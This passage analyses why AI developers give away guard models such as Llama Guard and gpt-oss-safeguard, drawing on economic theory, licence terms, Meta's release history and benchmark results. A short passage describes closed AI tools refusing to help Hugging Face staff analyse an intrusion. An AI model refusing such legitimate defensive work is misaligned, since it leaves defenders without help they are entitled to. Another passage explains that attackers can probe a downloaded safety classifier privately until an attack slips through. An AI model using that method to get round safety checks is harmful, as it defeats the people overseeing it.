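In the basic example, the extra $25 used to go to the outside vendor. A model seller that already supplied these customers' guardrails would gain nothing by making them free, because it would already be collecting $100, with $75 for the model and $25 for the guardrail.

Farrell and Katz (2000), in *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets*, derive the same result in a formal model. One company is the only seller of a main component, and several companies compete to supply a second component used with it. All buyers value quality equally. The best outside supplier can charge up to its cost plus the value of its quality lead over the next-best product, because buyers would switch to that product if it charged more.

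The vendor's price of $25 fits this rule if its guardrail adds $40 of value, the next-best one adds $15, and neither costs anything to supply. If the model seller then releases a free guardrail that adds $30, the vendor has to cut its price to $10, and the model seller can raise its own price from $75 to $90. Every buyer still prefers the vendor's guardrail, so nobody uses the free one, but its release moves $150,000 a month from the vendor to the model seller. Farrell and Katz call this an investment squeeze. A free guardrail can therefore hold down the price of paid ones even if it has few downloads.

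In this theory, the model seller wants good outside guardrails because they raise what customers will pay for the model. Farrell and Katz find that the seller of the main component usually has reason to help outside suppliers and no reason to shut them out. NVIDIA's free toolkit fits this pattern because it connects to paid detectors as well as free ones. But a vendor that expects to be forced to lower its prices has less reason to improve its product, so research spending could fall.

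### When the argument fails

Farrell and Katz assume that only one company sells the main component. Many companies sell language models, and competition can stop a model seller from collecting the gain from a free guardrail. If several equally good models each cost $50 to run and sell for that price, a free guardrail leaves the price at $50 and buyers keep the savings. Extra customers don't help the seller, because it makes no profit on them. The market for open models is close to this, since any hosting company can run the same weights. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing research on model prices, reports that open models cost about 84% less than closed ones because many hosts compete to offer them.

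The argument also fails if the developer gives the model away and earns nothing elsewhere. Lerner and Tirole point out that the owner of a freely licensed platform has no reason to push down the price of its complements, because it cannot raise the price of the platform. Spolsky criticized the computer maker Sun for a similar mistake, asking what it would have left to sell after promoting both free software and Java. Free software helps a company that sells hardware, but Java makes hardware interchangeable by letting the same program run on any make of computer.

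A developer that releases both its model and its guard therefore needs another source of income. According to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. NVIDIA can earn its income from chips. The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* suggests that NVIDIA may be the only company that can afford to give models away, and that doing so may become too expensive for Meta. That seems too strong, because other companies also have something to sell. Alibaba, for example, charges customers for hosting its open Qwen models (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*).

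Finally, a free guard may mostly help the developer's rivals. Llama Guard reads text, so it can check a reply from Qwen as well as one from Llama. If Meta's models had a tenth of the market, about nine tenths of the benefit could go to people using other models. Lerner and Tirole expect companies to contribute little when others share the benefits, unless the companies that benefit form a consortium and split the cost.

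A possible example of cost sharing is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which more than 40 technology companies launched in July 2026 to develop open-source tools for cyber defence. But *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses* (Chen, 2026) reports that the alliance also opposed calls to restrict open models, so sharing costs may not have been its main purpose. NVIDIA, which leads the alliance, has less reason than a model developer to worry about helping rival models, since it can sell chips to the companies that run them.

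A developer can limit the help to rivals by making the guard work best with its own model. Xu and colleagues analyse a similar choice for the models themselves. In their theory, a developer decides how much to charge and how open to be, knowing that a new competitor will soon arrive. Openness makes the model easier for customers to adapt, but some of what they build will also work with the competitor's model. The best strategy depends on how much customers learn that applies only to the first model:

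- If they learn little, they will leave anyway, so the developer opens the model fully and charges a high price while it can.
- If they learn somewhat more, the developer can keep them by restricting openness.
- If they learn a great deal, the developer charges a low price to build up their experience, and can afford to be more open again because switching would waste that experience.

A text classifier that works equally well with every model gives customers little reason to stay with the developer that released it. By this reasoning, a developer that wants to keep its customers would prefer a guard tied to its own model's format or tools.

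### Other reasons to release a guard

Developers may also release free guards to stop another company from controlling the market. The essay *Laws of Tech* describes how, in the 1980s, the computer maker DEC paid to develop the X Window System, free graphics software for Unix workstations. DEC feared that Sun's graphics software would become the standard and give Sun control of the workstation market. A free standard moved the competition back to hardware, where DEC was strong. A model developer could likewise release a guard so that no security vendor or cloud company can decide which models its customers may use. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) speculate that a large technology company might use openness against other established companies. A defensive release could be worthwhile even if it never raised the price of the developer's own model.

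Developers may also give guardrails away to learn from the people who use and modify them. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to estimate what developers of large general-purpose models gain from openness. They found that the immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs. They conclude that developers expect a later return, because outsiders' work helps improve the next generation of models. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between faster technical progress and immediate revenue.

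Jamison and Yu infer the size of this later return by assuming that developers chose the most profitable degree of openness. Their method could therefore count other motives, such as selling chips or blocking a rival, as expected gains from learning. They also studied general-purpose models, which cost far more to train than guards. A developer might release a small classifier for a much smaller benefit, such as the good publicity that Lerner and Tirole mention as a reason companies support open source.

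### What should happen to outside sellers

Whatever the developer's motive, a free guard model should push what companies can charge for basic classification towards the cost of computing. Basic classification includes tasks such as sorting messages into the usual harm categories. Copying the model's weights costs almost nothing, so any hosting company can offer the same classifier. If one charges much more than the cost of computing, its customers will switch to another host or run the model themselves. Spolsky calls the resulting price the "commodity price", the lowest that competing sellers of indistinguishable goods can sustain.

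Vendors with a better or more convenient product can still charge more than that. Spolsky points out that adopting free software still takes time, because users have to set it up, train staff and convert existing processes. Suppose a free guard provides $30 worth of protection a month but costs a small shop $12 in computing and staff time, for a net value of $18. A vendor whose managed service is worth $40 to the shop can charge up to $22. A large company with its own engineers might run the free guard for $2 per chatbot, which would reduce the vendor's maximum price to $12. Vendors should therefore find it easiest to keep customers that have no engineers to spare.

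Vendors should still be able to profit from services that free weights replace poorly. Red Hat built a business on support for Linux, the free operating system, and guardrail vendors can sell similar help. They can tune a classifier to a customer's traffic, although models that apply a written policy make this service less valuable. They can also update the classifier when attackers find new tricks, since downloaded weights don't change on their own. A company with fifty applications may pay a vendor to connect them all to one set of rules. A bank may need records showing which messages its chatbot blocked last year and why.

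Vendors can also accept legal responsibility for failures. Lerner and Tirole note that users worry more about open-source software because no vendor is liable if it fails. Meta's licence disclaims all liability for Llama Guard, so a customer that wants compensation has to pay someone else to accept that responsibility.

Free guards could even increase vendors' total sales. A vendor can build its product on Meta's or Alibaba's weights instead of training its own model, and companies that start with a free guard may later want more than it provides. Suppose vendors sell basic filtering to 10,000 customers at $25 a month, or $250,000 in total. Free guards then lead 40,000 companies to run guarded chatbots. If a quarter of them pay $30 a month for support and audit records, vendors collect $300,000 a month. If only a tenth do, vendors collect $120,000 a month, less than half the original total.

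Studies of phone app stores whose owners start to compete with the developers who sell through them have found effects in both directions. Google released a photo app for its Android phones in 2015. *Does Platform Owners Entry Crowd Out Innovation* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) suggests this could have led rival developers to innovate more, both by making them race to keep up and by drawing users' attention to photo apps in general. The later version, *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, followed 6,620 apps and found that innovation increased substantially after Google's entry.

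Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses*, found that Android developers reacted differently when the threat of Google entering their market grew. They innovated less on the threatened apps, raised their prices, and shifted their efforts to new apps and ones that Google did not threaten. Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023), in *Effects of platforms’ entry into own marketplace*, found that Apple's new apps helped outside developers, while Google's had a negative effect on Android.

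The higher prices in Wen and Zhu's study seem to contradict the prediction that competition from free products lowers prices. App developers may have stopped trying to win new users and charged their loyal ones more. Guardrail vendors could do the same, so the price of an established product might rise while basic filtering gets cheaper elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because a guardrail vendor can improve an open-weight model and sell the result if the licence allows it, whereas an app developer can't do this with Google's app.

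### Four predictions

The theory leads to four predictions that evidence about the guardrail market can test.

1. Developers with open models should release more free guards than developers with closed ones. A closed developer can build filters into its own service and include them in the price. Someone who downloads an open model runs it without those filters, so the developer has to supply a guard separately to make the model equally attractive. If closed developers released just as many, this would count against the complement argument. A difference in the expected direction would be weaker evidence, because a company that favours openness for other reasons would probably release both models and guards.

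2. Releases should stop when the complement stops. A developer that no longer offers open models, or has left the business that paid for them, has less reason to keep supplying free guards. Its other businesses also matter. Spolsky recounts that Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software. AOL later bought Netscape and dropped the servers, but kept paying for the browser, perhaps because it had entertainment to distribute over the web. Meta provides a test, since it launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without downloadable weights. If Meta mainly wanted to learn from outside developers, it might keep releasing guards anyway, because it still needs them for its own products.

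3. Prices of basic filtering should fall towards the cost of computing. Computing also gets cheaper over time, so prices would have to fall faster than that to support the theory. They should also fall most for tasks that free guards do well, such as sorting English text into standard harm categories.

4. Sellers should move to services that free weights replace poorly, such as tuning, monitoring, integration and audit records. If most vendors still earned their profits from basic classification years after good free guards appeared, the theory would be wrong about how closely the two compete. But vendors may also expand because AI agents create new risks, so a change in what they sell supports the theory only if free guards helped to cause it.

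## What developers' statements, licences and release histories show about their motives

An announcement is weak evidence of why a company gave a guard model away, because a company that mainly wanted to sell chips or win over regulators would probably still write about safety, which costs nothing. The company's conduct is stronger evidence, because it has to spend money training the model, decide what rivals may do with it, and either replace it when it gets old or leave it outdated. Most conduct still fits more than one motive, so the most useful cases are those in which two motives would lead a company to act differently.

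### The reasons developers give

Meta introduced Llama Guard as part of Purple Llama, a project for free safety tools and tests. The first release also included CyberSec Eval, which tests whether a language model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. Meta wrote that it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers and standardize trust and safety tools, since nobody could solve these problems alone. Joseph Spisak, a product director at Meta, gave a practical reason for common standards in Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023), saying there was "no real ground truth" for evaluating language models and that the field needed a community to work one out.

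Meta plausibly released Llama Guard both to help developers and to respond to political pressure. A small company that had downloaded Llama 2 probably had nobody to build a safety classifier, and Llama Guard gave it one. At the same time, the White House was pressing AI companies to do more about safety, and critics told Meta that its written guide to responsible use did too little to prevent misuse of an open model. Meta itself linked CyberSec Eval to the commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. Llama Guard only partly answered the critics, because it helps people who want a safe chatbot, but someone who downloads Llama to write phishing emails can leave it off.

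OpenAI gave a different reason, saying it released the gpt-oss-safeguard models as a research preview to get feedback from researchers and safety specialists. The models' method came from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that checks images, videos and chatbot replies in OpenAI's products. OpenAI spent months preparing the release with ROOST, the nonprofit that promotes free safety tools. ROOST helped find out what developers needed, test the models and write the documentation. The chat platform Discord was also an early tester. On the day of the release, ROOST opened a "model community" where people who moderate online platforms share test results and advice.

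This arrangement gives OpenAI free testing on kinds of content it might not see in its own products, which fits the idea that developers release models to learn from outsiders. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, praised the models in the announcement, but he wasn't an independent judge because ROOST had helped prepare them.

OpenAI kept Safety Reasoner private, but the free version doesn't seem to be much worse. The two did about equally well on a public moderation dataset from 2022, and Safety Reasoner was only marginally ahead on ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot. Although OpenAI ran these tests itself, the results count against the suspicion that it released a model it considered useless.

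Google presented ShieldGemma as a resource for researchers and for developers who need content moderation. Mistral made a more commercial case for Shieldstral. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* argues that every product that includes a language model has to answer questions such as whether an image is safe for a child, and that the right answer depends on the product. If that is true, a free model that answers these questions makes language models easier to adopt, and Mistral sells language models, custom training and computing, though it didn't spell out this connection.

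### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA, IBM and Mistral have also given reasons jointly, as members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched in July 2026. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that an agent's safety depends on its permissions, guardrails and logs as well as its language model, and that defenders can improve these parts only if they can inspect them. NVIDIA asks lawmakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and warns that blanket restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few closed providers. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) makes the same appeal.

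Their main example is a break-in at Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse the attack, closed AI tools refused to help because they could not tell defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on Hugging Face's own machines, to examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. This supports the case for open models, though it is a single incident and Hugging Face is an alliance member whose main business is hosting them. It also supports the case for guardrails that buyers control, since a security team using a guard model that applies written policies could write a rule that permits the analysis of malicious code.

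The Linux Foundation's launch announcement for the Open Secure AI Alliance lists 37 members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Meta was also missing, although the week before it had signed an open letter with NVIDIA, IBM, Microsoft and others opposing a ban on open-weight models. NVIDIA's roster has since grown to about 120 names and now includes Amazon, Intel and Samsung, but still not Meta, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

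Alliance membership is a poor predictor of which companies give guard models away. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba do so but are not members, while Microsoft and Amazon are members and charge for their guardrails. Most of the projects members have contributed concern other parts of security. For example, IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed software patches, and Microsoft's contribution uses AI agents to find bugs.

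The alliance's clearest link to guard models is Shieldstral, which Mistral released "as an inaugural member" eight days after the alliance launched. Mistral could hardly have built the model in that time, so the alliance was probably an opportunity to release it rather than the reason for doing so.

The alliance is better evidence of why companies defend open models. NVIDIA would lose chip customers if open models were banned. Free guardrail models help with this defence by letting the industry tell lawmakers that open models can have safeguards too.

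### What the licences allow

A licence shows how much control a developer was willing to give up. Most free guard models come under one of three sets of terms.

| | Llama community licence | Gemma Terms of Use | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard models | Llama Guard, Prompt Guard | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian 4.1, Shieldstral |
| Commercial use | Yes, but the largest companies need Meta's permission | Yes | Yes |
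| Banned uses | Those in Meta's acceptable use policy | Those in Google's prohibited use policy | None |
| Conditions for passing the model on | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama", and (in recent versions) begin a new model's name with "Llama" | Include the terms, mark changed files, and bind recipients to Google's use policy | Include the licence, mark changed files, and keep existing notices |
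| How a user can lose rights | By breaking the terms or suing Meta over intellectual property | By breaking the terms; Google may also restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks them | By suing over patents, which ends the patent licence |

A security company that built a product on ShieldGemma would have to write Google's list of banned uses into its own customer contracts. With Shieldstral, it would have to do little more than include a copy of the licence.

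Meta's earlier terms protected its business more directly. The Llama 3 licence, which covers Llama Guard 2, prohibited using outputs to improve a competing language model, as ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* notes. A guard model's outputs are its verdicts, so a vendor that used Llama Guard 2 to label training examples for a classifier based on Alibaba's Qwen would have risked breaking the licence. Later versions allow this if the new model's name begins with "Llama", which means Meta now asks rivals for credit instead of trying to stop them from learning from its models.

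The exception for companies with more than 700 million monthly users also fits a commercial motive better than a charitable one. A developer that cared only about public safety would want the biggest platforms to use its guard, because they reach the most people. But Meta used the same licence for the whole Llama family, so it may never have considered the exception separately for Llama Guard. LlamaFirewall is not a language model, and Meta released its code under the MIT licence, which has no such limit.

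OpenAI, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral gave up nearly all control over the guard models they released under Apache 2.0. They cannot later charge for the released versions or stop a competitor from selling them. This means they don't expect to earn money from those models directly, but it doesn't show whether they hope to earn it from something else.

Meta has since released a main model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called a step up from the "janky" Llama licences. Muse Glimmer is a small model for personal computers. The much larger Muse Spark Open has a new licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use the model free of charge (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Meta keeps a third model, Muse Wonder, entirely closed, citing security and performance (Kitson,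 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta has therefore given its most permissive terms to the model that competes least with what it sells.

### Meta's releases after Llama

Meta's release history is the best available test of its motives for releasing guardrail models, because the company stopped releasing open models for a time and then resumed.

| Main model | Date | Weights | New version of Llama Guard |
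|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open | Llama Guard, five months later |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Open | Llama Guard 2, same month |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Open | Llama Guard 3 (8B), same month |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Open | Llama Guard 3 (1B and 11B), same month |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | Open | None |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open | Llama Guard 4, same month |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | None |
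| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | None |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | None |

Until 2025, Meta released a new guard with nearly every new Llama model. The exception, Llama 3.3, updated only one size of the existing text model. Meta also built each guard from the models it was already releasing. For example, it made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The close timing would make sense if Meta saw the guard as a complement that made Llama more attractive. Meta may also have found it convenient, because a new main model gave it a better starting point for a new guard.

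Llama 4 got mixed reviews, and Meta reorganized its AI work in the summer of 2025. It launched Muse Spark the following April without releasing the weights. When VentureBeat asked what would happen to Llama, a Meta spokesperson said the current models would stay available but did not mention future ones. Meta's account of Muse Spark's safety measures includes guardrails that run at the product level, inside its own apps, so the company was still building them. But it had stopped giving new ones away, as the complement theory predicts for a developer with a closed model.

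The free guards didn't come back with the open models, although the theory also predicts that they would. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30B model that runs on a good laptop, on 10 August 2026. Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B* reproduces the model card, the developer's description of the model and its limits. In it, Meta "strongly" recommends using Muse Glimmer with additional guardrails. The list of released files contains the full model, two compressed versions, an image encoder and a small model that speeds up text generation, but no guard model.

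Llama 4's model card, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation*, named Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield as tools that developers "should deploy with Llama models or other LLMs". Muse Glimmer's card repeats the Llama 4 card's sentence about the importance of "system protections" word for word, but omits the one that named the tools. Meta writes that it tested Muse Glimmer with filters on prompts and replies, but doesn't identify the filters.

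Muse Glimmer would benefit from a guard model. In one of Meta's tests of attacks on agents, 28.4% of attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded, compared with 25.6% for a similar Google model and 40.3% for one from Alibaba. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends the model for private work on the user's own machine, where no hosting company checks the traffic.

Two months later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Meta acknowledged that open weights raise their own safety concerns and gave the model extra safety training to address them. It did not introduce a guard model in the announcement. Llama Guard 4 was still the current version in mid-2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and Meta released no successor with either open Muse model. Meta has not withdrawn the old tools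 and still links to them from the web page for its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024).

There are several possible explanations for the missing guard:

- Llama Guard 4 can check text from any language model, so Meta may have thought it good enough. In that case, it is odd that the Muse Glimmer card doesn't mention it.
- Other developers now supply free guards. Mistral released Shieldstral six days before Muse Glimmer. A company benefits from a cheap complement whoever pays for it, so Meta could save the money. But the card doesn't recommend anyone else's guard either.
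- A guard takes up memory. Meta compressed Muse Glimmer to fit on machines with 24 or 32 gigabytes, and even a compressed Llama Guard 4 would need about 6 more. Prompt Guard 2 is tiny and would have fitted easily.
- Meta may now rely more on training the main model to refuse harmful requests and resist attacks.
- The people who made Llama Guard may have left or moved to other work during the reorganization.

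Meta's political argument for open models had also changed. In 2023, Meta had to persuade Washington that open models could be safe, and a free guard model helped. By 2026, its main argument was about competition with China, and a guard model does little to support that argument. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes an essay that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published with Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States needs open models that can beat China's. Nolan suggests that Meta hoped to regain momentum after falling behind its rivals and to win government support.

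### Developers that keep their classifiers private

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and keeps its production classifiers private. In 2025 it published the method behind its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical weapons and similar dangers, but did not release the trained classifiers. OpenAI also keeps Safety Reasoner private, as Meta does with the guardrails in its apps.

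Security is one reason to keep a classifier private. Someone who has downloaded a classifier can test thousands of versions of an attack in private until one gets through. A company that hosts its classifier can see each failed attempt and close the attacker's account. The danger is greatest when the developer uses the public classifier to protect its own service. It can avoid much of this danger by releasing a separate model, as OpenAI did.

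Under the complement theory, Anthropic may also have a commercial reason not to release its filters. It builds them into its service, so a free download would mostly help people who run other companies' models.

All the large developers that give guard models away also release open language models, as the theory predicts. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-safeguard less than three months after gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years.

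This also has a technical explanation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, whose weights were already public, so releasing it revealed little that was secret. A developer that released a guard trained from a closed model would give away part of that model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a closed developer could start from someone else's open model, as NVIDIA did with Google's Gemma.

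A company can keep a classifier private and still care about other people's safety. Anthropic has released other safety software, including Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave. Releasing Petri doesn't give attackers a copy of the filter they are trying to beat, as releasing a classifier would.

### How well each motive fits

The motive of selling complements explains the most, including which companies release guards, why Meta timed its guards to match Llama, and why most developers chose licences that encourage wide use. Meta also had a hosted product to support in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* reported that Llama Guard 4 was available on a preview of the Llama API, which runs the models on Meta's machines. Meta's missing guards in 2026 are the main evidence against this motive, unless Meta decided that other companies' free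 guards were enough.

The motive of shifting responsibility to deployers fits the Muse Glimmer episode better. A developer that wants to limit its blame for harmful replies has to tell deployers to add guardrails, but doesn't have to supply any. ConductAtlas interprets the Llama 4 card this way, noting that anyone who leaves out the recommended tools is operating outside the safety design that Meta describes. The Muse Glimmer card also makes deployers responsible for assessing the risks to users under 18. Meta kept advising deployers to use guards after it stopped releasing new ones. This doesn't prove that Meta was trying to avoid blame, because the advice is sensible anyway, since a deployer such as a shop knows its customers and Meta doesn't.

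Reputation probably mattered in 2023, when critics were attacking Meta's approach to open models, and the rule about displaying "Built with Llama" shows that Meta wanted credit for what others built. But this motive is hard to test, because almost any free release improves a company's image. A company that cared a great deal about looking responsible could also easily have included a small guard in the Muse Glimmer package.

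One of Purple Llama's stated aims was to set standards. Meta took some steps towards this by recruiting partners such as AWS, Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft, and by basing its harm categories, from Llama Guard 2 onwards, on a list from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. By adopting a shared list, Meta gave up the chance to make its own list the standard. Other developers have mostly taken different approaches. Mistral argues that no single list of categories can be right for every product, and models that apply a buyer's own policy don't need one. If Meta hoped to gain lasting influence over the market through a standard, it hasn't succeeded.

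Developers mention public benefit more than any other motive, and it is the hardest to rule out. Meta recommended Llama Guard for use with rivals' models, and OpenAI released something close to its internal tool. Many of the people who built these guards may have mainly wanted to make chatbots safer. But executives decide which projects get money, and release histories mostly reflect their reasons. Public benefit alone would not explain why Meta stopped releasing free guards when it stopped releasing Llama models, since people were still using open models and still needed protection.

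A developer's motive for releasing a guard matters to buyers because the developer may abandon the guard along with the product it supported. A company that relies on Llama Guard 4 is using a classifier from April 2025 to check for new attacks.

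## Benchmark evidence on whether free models can replace paid products

Free guard models can push down the price of paid guardrails only if they are about as good at catching harmful messages and letting harmless ones through. Few researchers have tested this directly by running both on the same messages and counting the errors. Many more have compared free models with each other. Those comparisons also matter, because the free models differ so much that a company that picks the wrong one may get very little protection.

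### Fourteen free models on one test

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 free models on 79,331 English prompts. The researchers work at Domyn, an AI company that developed none of the models tested. They published the paper at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The researchers built the test from four public datasets, keeping only prompts that fit eight kinds of harm: violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of passages from ordinary web pages, supplied 67,521 prompts, or 85% of the total. BeaverTails, which people labelled, supplied 11,553. The other 257 came from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests that test whether chatbots refuse. They counted 43,393 prompts as unsafe and 35,938 as safe.

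The false positive rates in this table are calculated from the paper's recall and precision figures. The last two columns give recall on HarmBench and on the web text alone.

| Model | Size | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 84% | 69% | 46% | 100% | 80% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 77% | 75% | 31% | 99% | 73% |
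| WildGuard | 7B | 74% | 73% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 71% | 73% | 31% | 99% | 62% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8B | 69% | 77% | 25% | 99% | 62% |
| DynaGuard | 4B or 8B | 67% | 77% | 24% | 98% | 59% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 64% | 76% | 24% | 69% | 56% |
| EthicalEye | 270M | 60% | 67% | 36% | 7% | 71% |
| PoliteGuard | 110M | 59% | 57% | 54% | 17% | 61% |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 51% | 74% | 22% | 99% | 40% |
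| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45% | 82% | 12% | 82% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33% | 79% | 11% | 92% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 25% | 81% | 7% | 81% | 20% |
| MetaHateBERT | 110M | 16% | 65% | 10% | 2% | 18% |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 84.0% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 33.3% for Llama Guard 4 and 24.9% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a missed harmful message worse than a false alarm, and they call the lowest-ranked models dangerously conservative.

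A ranking by recall favours models that flag a lot. A program that flagged every message would come first, with a recall of 100%. Its F1 would be 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 models achieved.

The study found no clear link between a model's size and its recall (the correlation was 0.21, which could easily be chance). That helps the case for free models, because a buyer who can use a small one needs less computing power. But no model was best at everything. EthicalEye, a small classifier, caught 92% of the profanity but only 19% of the violence. Qwen3Guard caught 55% of the StrongREJECT requests, while five other models caught all of them.

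### What the low scores measure

The low scores partly reflect how the researchers decided which prompts were unsafe. For the web text, which made up 85% of the test, they labelled a prompt unsafe if its highest score from Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier, was above 0.5. Guard models were therefore scored on that portion by how well they agreed with another classifier.

The scores also averaged each prompt with the words that came next in the original text, which the guard models never saw. A harmless half-sentence that led into an insult could therefore be labeled unsafe, and a guard model that let it through would be marked wrong. Many other labels were close calls, with about 37,500 of the web prompts (56%) scoring within 0.1 of the threshold. Moving the threshold changed every model's results, but Qwen3Guard had the highest recall at every threshold tested.

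Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the HarmBench requests but only 22% of the unsafe web text. It caught 12% of the prompts labelled as profanity, which is not among its 14 categories, so a developer who wants to block swear words in a children's game should choose another model. The study offers little evidence for a bank worried about fraud, because the researchers removed most prompts about cybercrime, financial crime, illegal goods and privacy, which they classed as other kinds of risk.

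gpt-oss-safeguard's 24.9% score depends on the written policy as well as the model. Harsh and colleagues gave the model a policy for each category of harm but did not publish the wording. A policy that defined harassment narrowly would lower recall even if the model applied it perfectly. A buyer who wrote a different policy could therefore get a very different result.

Qwen3Guard ranked first only because the researchers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered recall to 46.75% and put the model tenth, but it would also have raised precision from 69% to 89% and cut the false positive rate from 46% to about 7%. Even then, Qwen3Guard would have caught more unsafe content than Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with slightly fewer false alarms than any of them.

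The paper also gives conflicting figures for false alarms. Besides the results table, it prints a confusion matrix for each model, a small grid showing how often the model's verdicts matched the labels. The table gives Llama Guard 4 an accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were correct) of 58.6%, but its matrix implies about 51.5%. Only Qwen3Guard's matrix matches its row in the table. The matrices for the other 13 models show more false alarms than the table does, but about the same recall.

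The table is probably right. A separate breakdown by dataset implies that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged about 3,950 prompts, which fits the table, while the grid implies about 9,600. The mistake doesn't affect the recall ranking, but the false positive rates in the grids make most of these models look worse than they are.

### False alarms in a million messages

If a company used Qwen3Guard to check a million messages, 1% of them harmful, the model would catch about 8,400 of the 10,000 harmful messages at the rates in the Domyn study. It would also flag about 455,000 of the 990,000 harmless ones, or 46%. Fewer than one in 50 flagged messages would be harmful, and a chatbot that blocked every flagged message would reject too many legitimate messages for a business to use.

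The same calculation for other models and settings gives these results:

| Model | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as unsafe | 8,400 | 1,600 | 455,000 | 1.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 6,900 | 3,100 | 249,000 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as safe | 4,700 | 5,300 | 68,000 | 6.4% |
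| Llama Guard 4 | 3,300 | 6,700 | 109,000 | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2,500 | 7,500 | 71,000 | 3.4% |

The models would almost certainly raise far fewer false alarms on real traffic than in the study, where the rates were too high for any of them to be usable. The study's harmless prompts were unusually hard to tell from harmful ones. All of them came from RealToxicityPrompts, and 54% had toxicity scores between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the cutoff for harmful. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to 0.3, only the 7,479 cleanest prompts still counted as safe. Their figures imply that Qwen3Guard flagged about 25% of those, compared with 46% of the full set. Even the cleanest prompts were fragments of web text and did not resemble ordinary user requests, such as a question about a late parcel.

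Recall could also be higher or lower in practice. The study used single prompts in English, but a harmful request to a real chatbot may come in another language or build up over several messages. The request may also be much more blatant than a web passage that Perspective scored at 0.51.

### Tests by a public body and by suppliers

GuardBench, an earlier test of free models, ran 13 models on 40 safety datasets. Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published it in 2024. The Commission sells no guardrail, so it had no commercial reason to favour any of the models. But Harsh and colleagues point out that most of the 13 were versions of Llama Guard or older moderation classifiers. GuardBench therefore mainly shows how free models compared with each other before Qwen3Guard and the policy-reading models existed.

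The benchmark paper also notes that there is no generally accepted list of what counts as unsafe. This makes it hard to combine results from 40 datasets, since a model can lose points on one for following the rules of another. The same problem affects any comparison of a free model with a paid product whose supplier defines harm differently.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) is little help to a buyer comparing classifiers. Its safety metrics describe how the models behave as chatbots, a use OpenAI doesn't recommend but tested because anyone can download the models and use them that way. The report compares them with the original gpt-oss models, and its tests in other languages also measure chat.

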